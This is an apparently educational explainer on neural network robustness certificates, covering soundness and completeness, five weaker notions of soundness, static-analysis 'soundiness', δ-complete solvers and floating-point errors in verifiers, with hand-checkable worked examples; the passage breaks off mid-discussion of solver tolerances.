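# Approximately Sound Verifiers and Robustness Certificates

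## What a robustness certificate claims and what soundness means

A robustness certificate is a claim that a neural network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Neural network verifiers issue these certificates. A verifier takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and it is sound if the property is true every time it returns "holds". Many working tools are not sound because they ignore rounding error, analyse an idealised network instead of the one that runs, have bugs, or rely on random sampling. Such tools are approximately sound at best, and how far anyone can rely on their certificates depends on which of these problems they have and how large it is.

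Interest in certificates comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost identical to an ordinary input but get a different label. Researchers have proposed many defences and often judged them by whether known attacks still worked. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that new attacks later defeated several defences that had looked successful at publication. More testing doesn't solve the problem, because the space of inputs is effectively infinite, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) observe in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. A certificate has to cover every input in its region, including untested ones.

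### The robustness property

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual statement of robustness for such a network f, which starts from an input x₀ whose correct class is y, a distance measure, and a radius ε. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single coordinate of the input. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel may change independently by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The allowed inputs therefore form a box centred on x₀.

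At each input x in the box, the margin is the gap between the correct class and its closest rival:

h(x) = the minimum, over all classes i ≠ y, of f_y(x) − f_i(x)

The network is robust at x₀ if h(x) > 0 for every x in the box. A counterexample is an x in the box with h(x) ≤ 0, and a single one makes the property false.

Whether the property holds therefore depends on the smallest margin in the region. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) treats verification as an optimisation problem, in which one finds the global minimum of the margin and checks its sign. If the minimum is positive, the property is true, and the size of the minimum is the slack. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Gradient descent isn't enough, because it may stop at a local minimum and provides no way to tell whether that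 minimum is global. The problem is difficult because of the activation functions between the layers, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. With ReLUs in the network, the problem is NP-hard.

Published definitions differ in small ways that can matter:

- Zhou and colleagues use the true label, whereas Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the label that the network itself gives to x₀. Under the second version a misclassified input can also earn a certificate, for a steadily wrong answer.
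- Zhou and colleagues count a tie between two classes as a failure. Szász and colleagues let it pass.
- Tjeng and colleagues cut the box down to valid inputs, so that no pixel goes below 0 or above 1.

A certificate covers one box, so a claim about a whole test set requires a separate check for every image in it. Tjeng and colleagues did this for a classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others. These results do not establish whether the classifier is robust around a new image.

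The same methods can check any property of the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that one", not only robustness. A common example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks. One property they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

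### Three answers, soundness and completeness

"Holds" means that the verifier claims a proof. "Violated" should come with a counterexample, and "unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. The notation varies. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these answers as 1, −1 and 0. The annual competition for these tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), uses "unsat" and "sat". Its specification file describes a counterexample, so "sat" means that a counterexample exists, not that the property is satisfied, and "unsat" means that the property holds.

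A verifier is sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "holds", and complete if it returns "holds" whenever the property is true. Either one is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and a program that always returns "holds" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a less trivial example, a method that runs an attack on the network and returns "holds" if the attack finds no counterexample. This method is complete because the attack can't find a counterexample when none exists, but it is unsound because the attack can miss one that does exist.

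Definitions of soundness and completeness vary, mostly in how they treat false alarms. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness, under which a verifier must never answer "unknown" and every "violated" answer must be correct. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead treats a false counterexample as unsoundness, since it requires a sound algorithm to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. In practice, a false counterexample is less worrying than an invalid proof because anyone can check it by running the network on it.

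"Sound" and "complete" trade places when people describe a tool as a bug finder instead of a prover. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis calls an analysis sound if its claims are true. A prover's claim is that there are no errors, so a sound prover misses none. This is why he writes that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A bug finder's claim is that the errors it reports are real, so a sound bug finder raises no false alarms but may still miss most of the bugs.

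The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" also flip between texts. *FAME* (2026), a work on explaining network decisions, describes soundness as "no false positives", while the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) says that sound verification prevents false negatives. Both mean the same behaviour, because *FAME* treats a certificate as the positive result and the survey treats a detected violation as the positive result. Bunel and colleagues use "complete" for an algorithm that gets every property right, so their term already includes soundness. With any of these texts, it is safest to check which error the word rules out.

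### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a sound verifier can fail to prove something true. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2. That is the ℓ∞ box of radius 0.1 around the point (0.5, 0.1). It has two hidden units:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The margin is a − b plus a bias, and the bias is 0.1 to begin with.

Over this box, x₁ + x₂ ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, x₁ cancels, and the margin is 2x₂ + 0.1. Its minimum is 0.1, which it reaches wherever x₂ = 0, so the property is true.

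Plain interval arithmetic fails to prove that the margin stays positive. It keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity, here [0.4, 0.8] for a and [0.2, 0.6] for b. Its lower bound on the margin combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1. No input produces that combination, because the smallest a needs x₁ = 0.4 and the largest b needs x₁ = 0.6. The intervals don't record that a and b share their inputs, which *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls the input dependency problem.

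A lower bound of −0.1 proves neither robustness nor its absence, because the true minimum is at least −0.1 and could be negative or positive. A sound verifier that has only this bound must return "unknown". This makes the verifier incomplete, which is acceptable.

If the bias is changed to −0.01, the margin becomes 2x₂ − 0.01, which is zero or negative wherever x₂ is at most 0.005, so the property is false. The failures all lie in a strip along one edge of the box, 0.005 wide out of 0.2, or 2.5% of the region. A verifier that returns "holds" has issued a false certificate, even though the network gives the right answer on the other 97.5% of the box. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.21 and again leads to "unknown". The bound is much the same whether the property is true or false, so an "unknown" by itself is weak evidence of a fault.

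### How verifiers reach "holds"

Solver-based verifiers write the network, the box and the negation of the property as one set of constraints, then check whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the property holds. Each ReLU has two cases, on and off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex temporarily allows violations of the ReLU equations, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, but splitting about a tenth of them was often enough to settle the rest. Tjeng and colleagues use mixed-integer programming instead. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output r, they add a variable d that must be 0 or 1 and require r ≥ 0,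 r ≥ z, r ≤ u·d and r ≤ z − l·(1 − d). Setting d = 1 forces r = z, and d = 0 forces r = 0. A unit whose input can't change sign doesn't need this variable, which let them handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. In the two-input network neither unit needs one, and the solver finds the minimum of 0.1 immediately. Given enough time, these methods are complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

**Bound propagation with branch and bound.** These tools compute a lower bound on the minimum margin instead of searching for the exact minimum. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the common method. Where a ReLU's input may have either sign, the tools bound its output between two straight lines. They then work backwards through the layers to get a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin and is easy to minimise over a box. If the result is above 0, the property holds.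 If it is below 0, the tool branches by splitting the problem in two, usually by fixing one ReLU to on in one half and off in the other, and bounds each half separately. It returns "holds" once every piece has a positive bound.

On the two-input network with bias 0.1, linear bounds are exact, so no branching is necessary. Interval bounds need branching, and the result depends on which input's range is cut. Cutting the range of x₂ in half leaves a lower bound of −0.1 on the worst piece. Cutting the range of x₁ in half raises that bound to 0, but the proof needs a bound above 0. Cutting the range of x₁ into quarters raises the bound to 0.05 on every piece, which completes the proof.

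Branching doesn't guarantee completeness by itself. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that earlier work had usually assumed it did, and that the assumption can fail even when the tool checks every piece with a sound bounding method. Wang and colleagues explain that this happens because some combinations of on and off match no input, and a bounding method that ignores the splits can't detect that they are empty. Their own method accounts for the splits. It powers alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, and nearly all the other entrants also push bounds or sets of values through the network in some form.

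A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so moving the input by a distance δ changes the margin by at most L·δ. If the margin at x₀ is larger than L·ε, it can't reach 0 inside the box. At the centre of the two-input box, with bias 0.1, the margin is 0.3. The smallest valid constant is 2, so the margin stays at or above 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the property holds. Multiplying together separate limits for each layer takes little compute, but here it gives a constant of 4, which lowers the bound to −0.1, and the answer is "unknown". Too large a constant can only make the verifier less complete, but one that is too small, for instance because someone estimated it from sampled slopes, can produce a false certificate.

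Randomised smoothing replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one and certifies that instead. The smoothed classifier outputs whichever class the original network picks most often on copies of the input with random noise added. If one class wins by a wide enough majority, a theorem gives a radius, usually in straight-line distance, within which the winner can't change. Nobody can compute the majority exactly for a large network, so the tool estimates it from many noisy copies and accepts a small, preset chance of being wrong. Because the tool only has to run the network, it works on networks that are too large for solvers. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if someone deploys the original network.

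### What a wrong "holds" costs

After an "unknown", people can try a tighter method or allow more time, which lets a complete verifier settle more cases. They can also accept a smaller radius, retrain the network, or keep whatever safeguard they already had. When Katz and colleagues tested their first ACAS Xu property on 45 networks, they proved it for 41 and ran out of time on four, so an engineer reading the result knows which four still need another check.

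A false "holds" removes the reason to check further. Someone who believes that a network never advises "clear of conflict" with an aircraft straight ahead may well remove the backup that would have caught the error. The error is also hard to notice because a wrong "holds" usually comes with nothing to test, whereas a wrong "violated" comes with an input that the user can run. In the two-input network with bias −0.01, a user who sampled inputs uniformly from the box would see 39 correct answers for every wrong one and might feel reassured, but an attacker would deliberately choose inputs from the strip where the answers are wrong.

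The competition's scoring reflects some of this. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns 0 and an incorrect result loses 150. One mistake cancels fifteen correct answers, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below one in sixteen. The organisers generally don't know the true answers in advance, and when tools disagree they mark a "holds" as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so some false certificates may go unpenalised. The 150-point penalty is also a contest rule, and it applies to a wrong "violated" as well. For a system that keeps aircraft apart, a one-in-sixteen chance of a false certificate would be far too high.

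## Five ways a verifier can be less than fully sound

"Approximately sound" has no agreed definition, and similar phrases can mean different things. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (2021) applies the phrase to the program under test. An algorithm uses random test inputs to decide whether the program is approximately sound, and the algorithm is "δ-probably approximately sound" if, for every program, its chance of wrongly approving is at most δ. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses "approximated verifiers" for tools that compute a region containing every possible output of the network and then check the property on that larger region. This approximation can't cause a false certificate, so these tools are fully sound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural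 Networks using Branch and Bound* describes some methods as both "probably sound" and generally unsound.

With labels this unreliable, it is safer to write out what follows from a "holds" answer. For a fully sound verifier, the following is true for every network and every region R, where h is the margin:

"holds" ⇒ h(x) > 0 for every x in R

A verifier can be less than fully sound in at least five ways. The two-input network with bias −0.01 is useful for comparing them. Its margin is 2x₂ − 0.01, so the property fails on the strip where x₂ is at most 0.005.

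### Soundness under stated assumptions

Here the verifier comes with a list of conditions on the network, its inputs or the machine that runs it:

if the conditions are true, "holds" ⇒ h(x) > 0 for every x in R

The guarantee still covers every input in the region, but only if the problem meets the conditions. If a certificate is false, at least one condition was not met, and the guarantee does not limit how many counterexamples there are or how far their margins fall below zero.

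Suppose a verifier assumes that x₂ is never below 0.01, perhaps because x₂ comes from a sensor that supposedly can't report smaller values. The smallest margin over the remaining inputs is 2 × 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.01, so "holds" is correct under the assumption. If the sensor reports 0.003, the margin is −0.004 and the network gives the wrong answer. The verifier's calculations are still correct, but anyone who relied on the certificate without reading the condition wouldn't know that it excludes this input.

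Many of the conditions concern computing. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output that the network would have at full precision. Deployed networks round their results, so a theoretically sound certificate covers them only if rounding doesn't change the answer. Another condition, rarely stated, is that the verifier's code is correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that bugs can make a verifier unsound even if its design is rigorous. Proofs about verifiers have conditions too. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a procedure that checks a certifier's design on a symbolic network. The result applies only to the real networks that this symbolic network covers.

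### Soundness up to a tolerance

A verifier with tolerance τ may be wrong, but only by less than τ:

"holds" ⇒ h(x) > −τ for every x in R

This guarantee covers every network, region and input, and only the threshold is weaker. If a certificate is false, every counterexample has a margin between −τ and 0, but there can be any number of them.

The smallest margin in the two-input example is −0.01. A verifier that computes this minimum exactly and compares it with −0.02 returns "holds". The certificate is false, but the error is within the tolerance.

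Even a small tolerance can matter, because an input with margin −0.01 gets the wrong label, as does one with margin −10. The size of a violation also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the network's decisions but turns a violation of 0.01 into one of 10. A tolerance is therefore informative only when compared with the margins the network usually produces.

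Tolerances mostly come from numerical solvers. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) notes that most leading linear programming solvers return approximate solutions, which may not satisfy the constraints. A verifier built on such a solver is sound up to a tolerance only if someone has proved a bound on the resulting error in the margin.

### Soundness with a stated probability

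Some verifiers use random numbers. For such a verifier, the guarantee is that for every network and region where the property is false:

Pr(the verifier answers "holds") ≤ α

The probability is over the verifier's own random draws, and the network and region must be fixed before the draws. This idea is standard in the theory of computation. The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation defines it for verifiers that read only a few randomly chosen places in a long proof. For every false statement and every supposed proof of it, the chance that the verifier accepts must be below one half, so a dishonest prover can't get around this bound by writing a cleverer proof. Independent runs shrink the error to below one in a thousand after ten runs.

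If an unlucky run produces a false certificate, that certificate can be wrong by any amount and on any number of inputs. α bounds the probability that the verifier certifies a network that violates the property, not the probability that a given certificate is false. If someone ran a verifier with α = 0.08 on a thousand networks that all violate the property, they could expect up to 80 certificates, all of them false.

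A verifier could draw 100 inputs uniformly from the two-input box and return "holds" if all of them have a positive margin. Each draw misses the strip with probability 0.975, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. With 200 draws, this drops to 0.6%.

This verifier still doesn't qualify as sound with probability 0.92, because the definition requires one α that works for every network. With a bias of −0.00001, the strip is a thousand times narrower, and 100 draws miss it more than 99% of the time. The 8% failure rate applies to one network, and a user can't calculate it without already knowing the width of the strip. Sampling can support the weaker property that failures are rare.

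### A guarantee for most inputs

This guarantee allows some of the region to fail:

"holds" ⇒ h(x) ≤ 0 on at most a fraction β of R

Counterexamples may exist, with arbitrarily low margins, but they make up at most a fraction β of the region. This fraction depends on the sampling distribution, so the guarantee must state that distribution.

The two-input network fails on 2.5% of its box under the uniform distribution, so a verifier can correctly answer "holds" with β = 5% but not with β = 1%. The choice of distribution can matter more than the choice of β. If x₂ is exactly 0 in a tenth of the inputs that arrive in practice, the network fails on at least a tenth of those inputs, regardless of its failure rate under the uniform distribution.

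Tools that estimate the fraction by sampling also need a stated probability, since the sample may be unrepresentative. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "soundness" in this probabilistic sense. Its algorithm runs a series of statistical tests and stops as soon as one is conclusive, and its soundness proof shows that the chance of a wrong answer over the whole series is at most δ. A reader who sees only the word "soundness" could easily take it to mean that no counterexample exists.

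### Heuristic verifiers

A heuristic verifier has no proven guarantee of this kind. It may be right nearly every time, but we can learn how often only from experience, and a false certificate can be wrong in any way.

For instance, a tool might divide the two-input box into a 5 × 5 grid, test the center of each cell, and answer "holds" if all 25 margins are positive. The smallest tested margin is 0.03, at the centers where x₂ = 0.02, so the tool answers "holds" and is wrong. Using the margin's Lipschitz constant, which is 2, makes the method sound. Every input is within 0.02 of a cell center, so its margin could be as much as 0.04 lower than the tested value. The lower bound is then 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, and the tool has to answer "unknown". Both versions run the same 25 tests, but the second also accounts for the inputs between them.

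### Why none of the five implies another

A tolerance limits how negative the margin can be, but not how many inputs fail. A network with margin −0.01 on its whole box passes at τ = 0.02 and gets every input wrong. A guarantee for most inputs limits the number of failures, but the margin could still reach −1,000 on the small part of the box that fails. A stated probability limits neither the number of failures nor their size, but running the verifier again may expose the mistake, whereas a deterministic verifier with a tolerance will repeat its false certificate every time.

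Soundness under assumptions is stronger than all of these if the assumptions are true, because it rules out every counterexample. It guarantees nothing if they are false, whereas an unconditional tolerance would still apply. A heuristic verifier has none of the four guarantees by definition, but it might make fewer mistakes on a particular set of networks than a tool that has one of them.

A single verifier can also combine several weaknesses, and its users need to know each of them. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) states them separately for a method of checking a computation that someone else has carried out with approximate numbers. Each of the main checks has a threshold for how far off a result may be, and an error probability for how often the check may miss a result that is further off than that. Reducing one doesn't by itself reduce the other.

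### Soundiness in program analysis

Researchers who analyse ordinary software dealt with the same problem earlier. A static analyser examines a program's code without running it, and it is sound if its result covers every possible execution. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that doesn't make unsound choices on purpose. The choices usually involve features that are hard to predict. JavaScript's eval, for example, runs text as code, and an analyser often can't tell what the text will be. Practical analysers tend to assume that this code does nothing, although a sound one would have to allow for it doing anything.

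They argued that this is acceptable mainly because treating every feature soundly makes the results too imprecise to be useful and slows the tool down, since it has to track a huge number of behaviours that never occur. They proposed the word "soundy" for an analysis that handles most features soundly and deliberately ignores a few that experts know about, to distinguish such tools from those whose designers don't concern themselves with soundness at all. They also asked researchers to state clearly what they leave out, since many papers mention it only in passing and a casual reader may conclude that the analysis is sound.

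"Sound except for some features" has no fixed meaning until someone lists the exceptions. Bertrand Meyer describes soundiness in Communications of the ACM as "soundness outside of cases that the technology cannot handle yet". Those cases differ between tools and change as each tool develops, so two soundy analysers may have different guarantees. Smaragdakis, one of the manifesto's ten authors, said in a 2016 talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, that analyses which are sound for a restricted model of a language are typically not sound for the full language.

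Livshits and colleagues point out that listing the features an analysis doesn't handle soundly is of little help if nearly every real program uses them. Very few large JavaScript programs, for example, avoid eval entirely. When the researchers asked experts how common the dangerous features of C and C++ are, nobody could name a reliable survey.

Under the five definitions, a soundy tool is sound under stated assumptions if it has a complete list of exceptions that users can check against their own program, and a heuristic verifier if it doesn't. Rounding is the closest parallel to eval for neural networks. A certificate that is "sound except for floating-point error" has an exception that applies to practically every deployed network, so it also needs an argument about how large the error can be.

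The manifesto's case for tolerating unsoundness applies only partly to robustness certificates. Its examples of users who can tolerate unsoundness include code editors with auto-complete and general-purpose bug detectors, and it explicitly contrasts bug detectors with program verifiers. A bug detector that misses some bugs is less useful, but the bugs it does report are still worth fixing. A robustness certificate has no such partial value, because its only content is the claim that no adversarial example exists in the certified region.

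### How much the unsound choices cost

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015) tested the unsound assumptions of Clousot, a widely used commercial analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, against real code. They spent two years collecting these assumptions from publications, tests and discussions with Clousot's designers. One assumption is that integers never overflow. Overflow happens when adding 1 to a computer's largest integer wraps around to the smallest. Because Clousot ignores this, it accepts a claim that a number is above the minimum after adding 1, even though overflow can make the claim false.

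The researchers wrote a program that inserts a check into the code wherever Clousot makes one of eleven kinds of assumption. They applied it to 978 methods (functions) from six open-source projects, then ran the projects' own tests to see which checks failed.

- Clousot analysed 326 methods, or 33%, without any of these assumptions. Many of them were very short, such as methods that only read or set a value.
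- The tests reached assumptions in 396 of the other 652 methods. At least one assumption was false in 55 of the 396, or about 14%. The rate for individual projects ranged from 2% to 26%.
- The false assumptions occurred at 70 places in the code. The researchers inspected the whole method around each one and found no error that Clousot had missed as a result.

The last result is encouraging because false assumptions were often irrelevant to what Clousot was checking. In one password library, over 100 million overflow checks failed, nearly a third of those executed. All the failures came from four places in a single loop where the programmers apparently expected overflow.

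Christakis and colleagues discuss the limits of this evidence. All the projects passed their own tests, so their developers had already fixed any errors those tests could reveal. The study did not measure several other sources of unsoundness, including concurrency and some of Clousot's treatment of floating-point numbers. Finding 70 harmless cases in ordinary software is also weak evidence about a setting where an attacker searches for a harmful one.

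Where researchers start from programs with known bugs, the cost looks much higher. Heo, Oh and Yi, in *Machine-Learning-Guided Selectively Unsound Static Analysis*, tested two analysers for the language C. One looks for a security flaw in which a program uses text from outside as a formatting instruction, and the other looks for writes or reads beyond the end of a block of memory. They ran each in three versions:

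| Version | Formatting flaws found (of 106) | False alarms | Memory errors found (of 138) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound everywhere | 16 | 5 | 33 | 104 |
| Sound everywhere | 106 | 276 | 118 | 677 |
| Unsound only where a learned model predicts no harm | 92 | 27 | 96 | 266 |

Ignoring calls to unknown library code, a common shortcut, made the verifier miss 90 of the 106 formatting flaws. The selective version found most of them with far fewer false alarms than the sound one, but it is a heuristic verifier because its learned predictions have no proven bound. Even the version labeled sound found only 118 of the 138 memory errors, presumably because "sound" here refers only to its treatment of loops and library calls.

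Soundness usually brings false alarms like those in the table. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves how many mistakes it can cause in verifiers that learn to check step-by-step reasoning. A learner that may err in either direction makes a number of mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. For some sets of candidates, a learner that never wrongly approves anything must make almost as many mistakes as there are candidates. With 1,024 candidates, that is on the order of ten mistakes for the first learner and 1,023 for the second.

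### Delta-complete procedures

It is also possible to accept approximation and still never issue a false certificate. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, do this by allowing errors in only one of the two answers. Their solvers take a formula and look for values that satisfy it. To check robustness, a user would ask for an input x in the region with h(x) ≤ 0. The solver gives one of two answers:

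- "unsat" means that no such x exists, so the property holds.
- "δ-sat" means that some x satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the formula, in which every equation f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ. For the robustness question, written with the margin as a single function of the input, the relaxed version asks for h(x) ≤ δ.

When "unsat" and "δ-sat" are both true, the solver may return either. "Unsat" is exact, while "δ-sat" can be a false alarm, but only if the margin comes within δ of zero. Gao and colleagues call such errors one-sided and δ-bounded.

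The table compares this with the earlier verifier that computes the smallest margin and returns "holds" if it is above −0.02. The comparison uses the two-input network with different biases. The network's smallest margin always equals its bias, because x₂ can be 0.

| Bias | Property | Verifier with tolerance 0.02 | δ-complete solver with δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | false | "violated" | δ-sat |
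| −0.01 | false | "holds" (false certificate) | δ-sat |
| 0.01 | true | "holds" | unsat or δ-sat (possible false alarm) |
| 0.1 | true | "holds" | unsat |

Both tools have the same slack, and both can be wrong when the margin is close to zero. The δ-complete solver's mistakes are all false alarms, which users can investigate by running the returned input through the network or by trying again with a smaller δ. At δ = 0.005, the solver has to return "unsat" for the network with bias 0.01.

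No algorithm can solve every exact problem of this kind once formulas may contain the sine function, but Gao and colleagues proved that the relaxed problem is always solvable if the variables have bounded ranges and the functions are computable. For a single equation f(x) = 0, the algorithm in their proof lays a grid over the region, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any input and its nearest grid point. It then computes f at each grid point with an error below δ/8 and checks whether the result's absolute value is below δ/2.

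- If some grid point passes, the true value there is below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8. This is less than δ, so "δ-sat" is correct.
- If none passes, the true value at every grid point is at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 in size. Between grid points it can shrink by less than δ/4, so it stays above δ/8 everywhere. It never reaches zero, and "unsat" is correct.

This generalizes the repaired 5 × 5 grid test. A known limit on how fast the function changes extends the test's results to all the inputs between the tested ones.

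A full grid would be far too large, so working solvers use interval constraint propagation. The solver starts with the whole region as a box and uses interval arithmetic to cut away parts that can't contain a solution. When it can't cut any more, it splits the box and continues with each piece. If nothing is left, it answers "unsat". If a piece remains after shrinking below a preset size, it answers "δ-sat". Gao and colleagues show that this works exactly when the cutting step meets three requirements: it never enlarges a box, it leaves only boxes that might still contain a solution according to interval arithmetic, and it never discards a real solution. The last requirement keeps "unsat" exact, because without it a solver could discard everything immediately and certify any network.

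The tool dReal implements the method and lets the user choose δ. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the method to formulas that include statements about all values of a variable. Gao and colleagues argue that even a false alarm is informative when checking whether a system can reach an unsafe state, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This argument doesn't apply in mathematics, where a theorem that is nearly false is still true, so the user can only lower δ and try again.

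dReal's "unsat" answers are sound only if its numerical code computes intervals correctly. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, report that the standard C library in a version of Ubuntu returned a value above 10⁵³ for a sine, which can never exceed 1. The error affected every solver that used the library, including dReal. In response, Gao, Kong and Clarke had the solver produce proofs that a separate program can check, though the checker could not confirm every "unsat" answer.

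### Which side the error is on

Whether a tool's errors can produce false certificates depends first on their direction. For the two-input network with bias −0.01, the true minimum is −0.01 and the interval bound is −0.21. This error of 0.2 is large for this network, but it leads only to "unknown". A bound just 0.011 too high would be 0.001, and the verifier would issue a false certificate. A "holds" result is therefore more trustworthy from a tool with large errors on the safe side than from one with tiny errors on the unsafe side.

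A verifier can even use approximate calculations without ever giving a wrong definite answer. *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (2025) describes a verifier for differential privacy, a limit on how much one person's data can affect a program's output. The verifier approximates the necessary probabilities, yet its answers of "private" and "not private" are always correct. However, it may need higher precision before it can give either answer, and for some borderline private programs it may never give one.

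The size of the error still affects whether people use the tool. Meyer observes that false alarms should in theory be much less serious than missed violations, but in practice can be almost as bad.

When the size of the error has a proven limit, the user can adjust the check so that the verifier may reject some true properties but won't certify false ones. If a verifier has a tolerance of 0.02, a "holds" result guarantees only that the margin is above −0.02. If the user subtracts 0.02 from the margin before verification, "holds" guarantees that the original margin is above 0. The two-input network with bias 0.1 still passes, but the one with bias −0.01 no longer does. Only true properties with a smallest margin of 0.02 or less may lose their certificates. The same adjustment can't correct for a false assumption or an unlucky random draw, because neither limits how far below zero the margin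 may be.

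## Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations

The proofs behind most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the verifiers run in floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds any result that doesn't fit. A verifier with a correct algorithm can therefore compute a lower bound slightly above the true minimum margin, and if that minimum is below zero, the verifier may issue a false certificate. Rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem, because even a verifier that calculated exactly could be wrong about a network that rounds.

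### How a negative margin becomes positive

The two common formats are float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, and float32, which keeps 24. Rounding to the nearest available number changes the result of one operation by at most one part in 2⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) in float64 and one part in 2²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in float32. This error is usually harmless, but a later subtraction can leave little except the error. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Near 10²⁰, neighbouring float64 numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 has no effect and the computed answer is 0.

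Bound propagation can go wrong in the same way. For a short example, suppose a computer keeps only two significant decimal digits. A verifier has reached the last layer of a network, where the margin is 1.2h₁ + 1.4h₂ − 0.6h₃. It has computed the bounds h₁ ≥ 1.3, h₂ ≥ 1.4 and h₃ ≤ 5.9, and some input in the box reaches all three bounds at once.

| Step | Exact | Two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 1.3 | 1.56 | 1.6 |
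| 1.4 × 1.4 | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| Sum of these products | 3.52 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 × 5.9 | 3.54 | 3.5 |
| Lower bound on the margin | −0.02 | 0.1 |

The true margin at that input is −0.02, so the property is false, but the verifier computes 0.1 and returns "holds". All three products happened to round in the direction that raises the bound. With other numbers, the errors might cancel or lower the bound, since rounding to nearest isn't biased in the safe direction.

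Real floating-point formats have much smaller rounding errors, but real networks sum many more terms. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a standard limit on the error in a sum of n products. The error is at most nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. For an image with 784 pixels, nu/(1 − nu) is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in float32 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ in float64. When large terms nearly cancel, an error that is tiny relative to their combined size can still exceed the remaining margin.

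Certificates based on a radius have the same weakness. Murray describes work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, who showed that rounding can make a computed radius larger than its true value and found adversarial examples at distances between the two.

### Tolerances in linear and mixed-integer solvers

Solver-based verifiers pass their constraints to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. Because the solver also rounds, it accepts points that violate a constraint by less than a feasibility tolerance, and it treats a value as whole if it is within an integrality tolerance of the nearest whole number.

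In the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, the variable d should be 0 when a ReLU is off. The constraint r ≤ u·d, where u is the upper limit on the unit's input, then forces the output r to be 0. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solver accepts d = 0.000001 as 0, so r can be as large as u × 10⁻⁶. This is negligible if u is 10, but if large weights have pushed u up to a million, a unit that is supposedly off can output 1.

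These tolerances let in extra points, so by themselves they tend to cause false alarms. False certificates come from errors in the solver's argument that no solution exists. To prove a lower bound, a linear solver multiplies the constraints by non-negative numbers and adds them so that the result matches the quantity it wants to bound. The solver also rounds these multipliers and accepts an approximate match.

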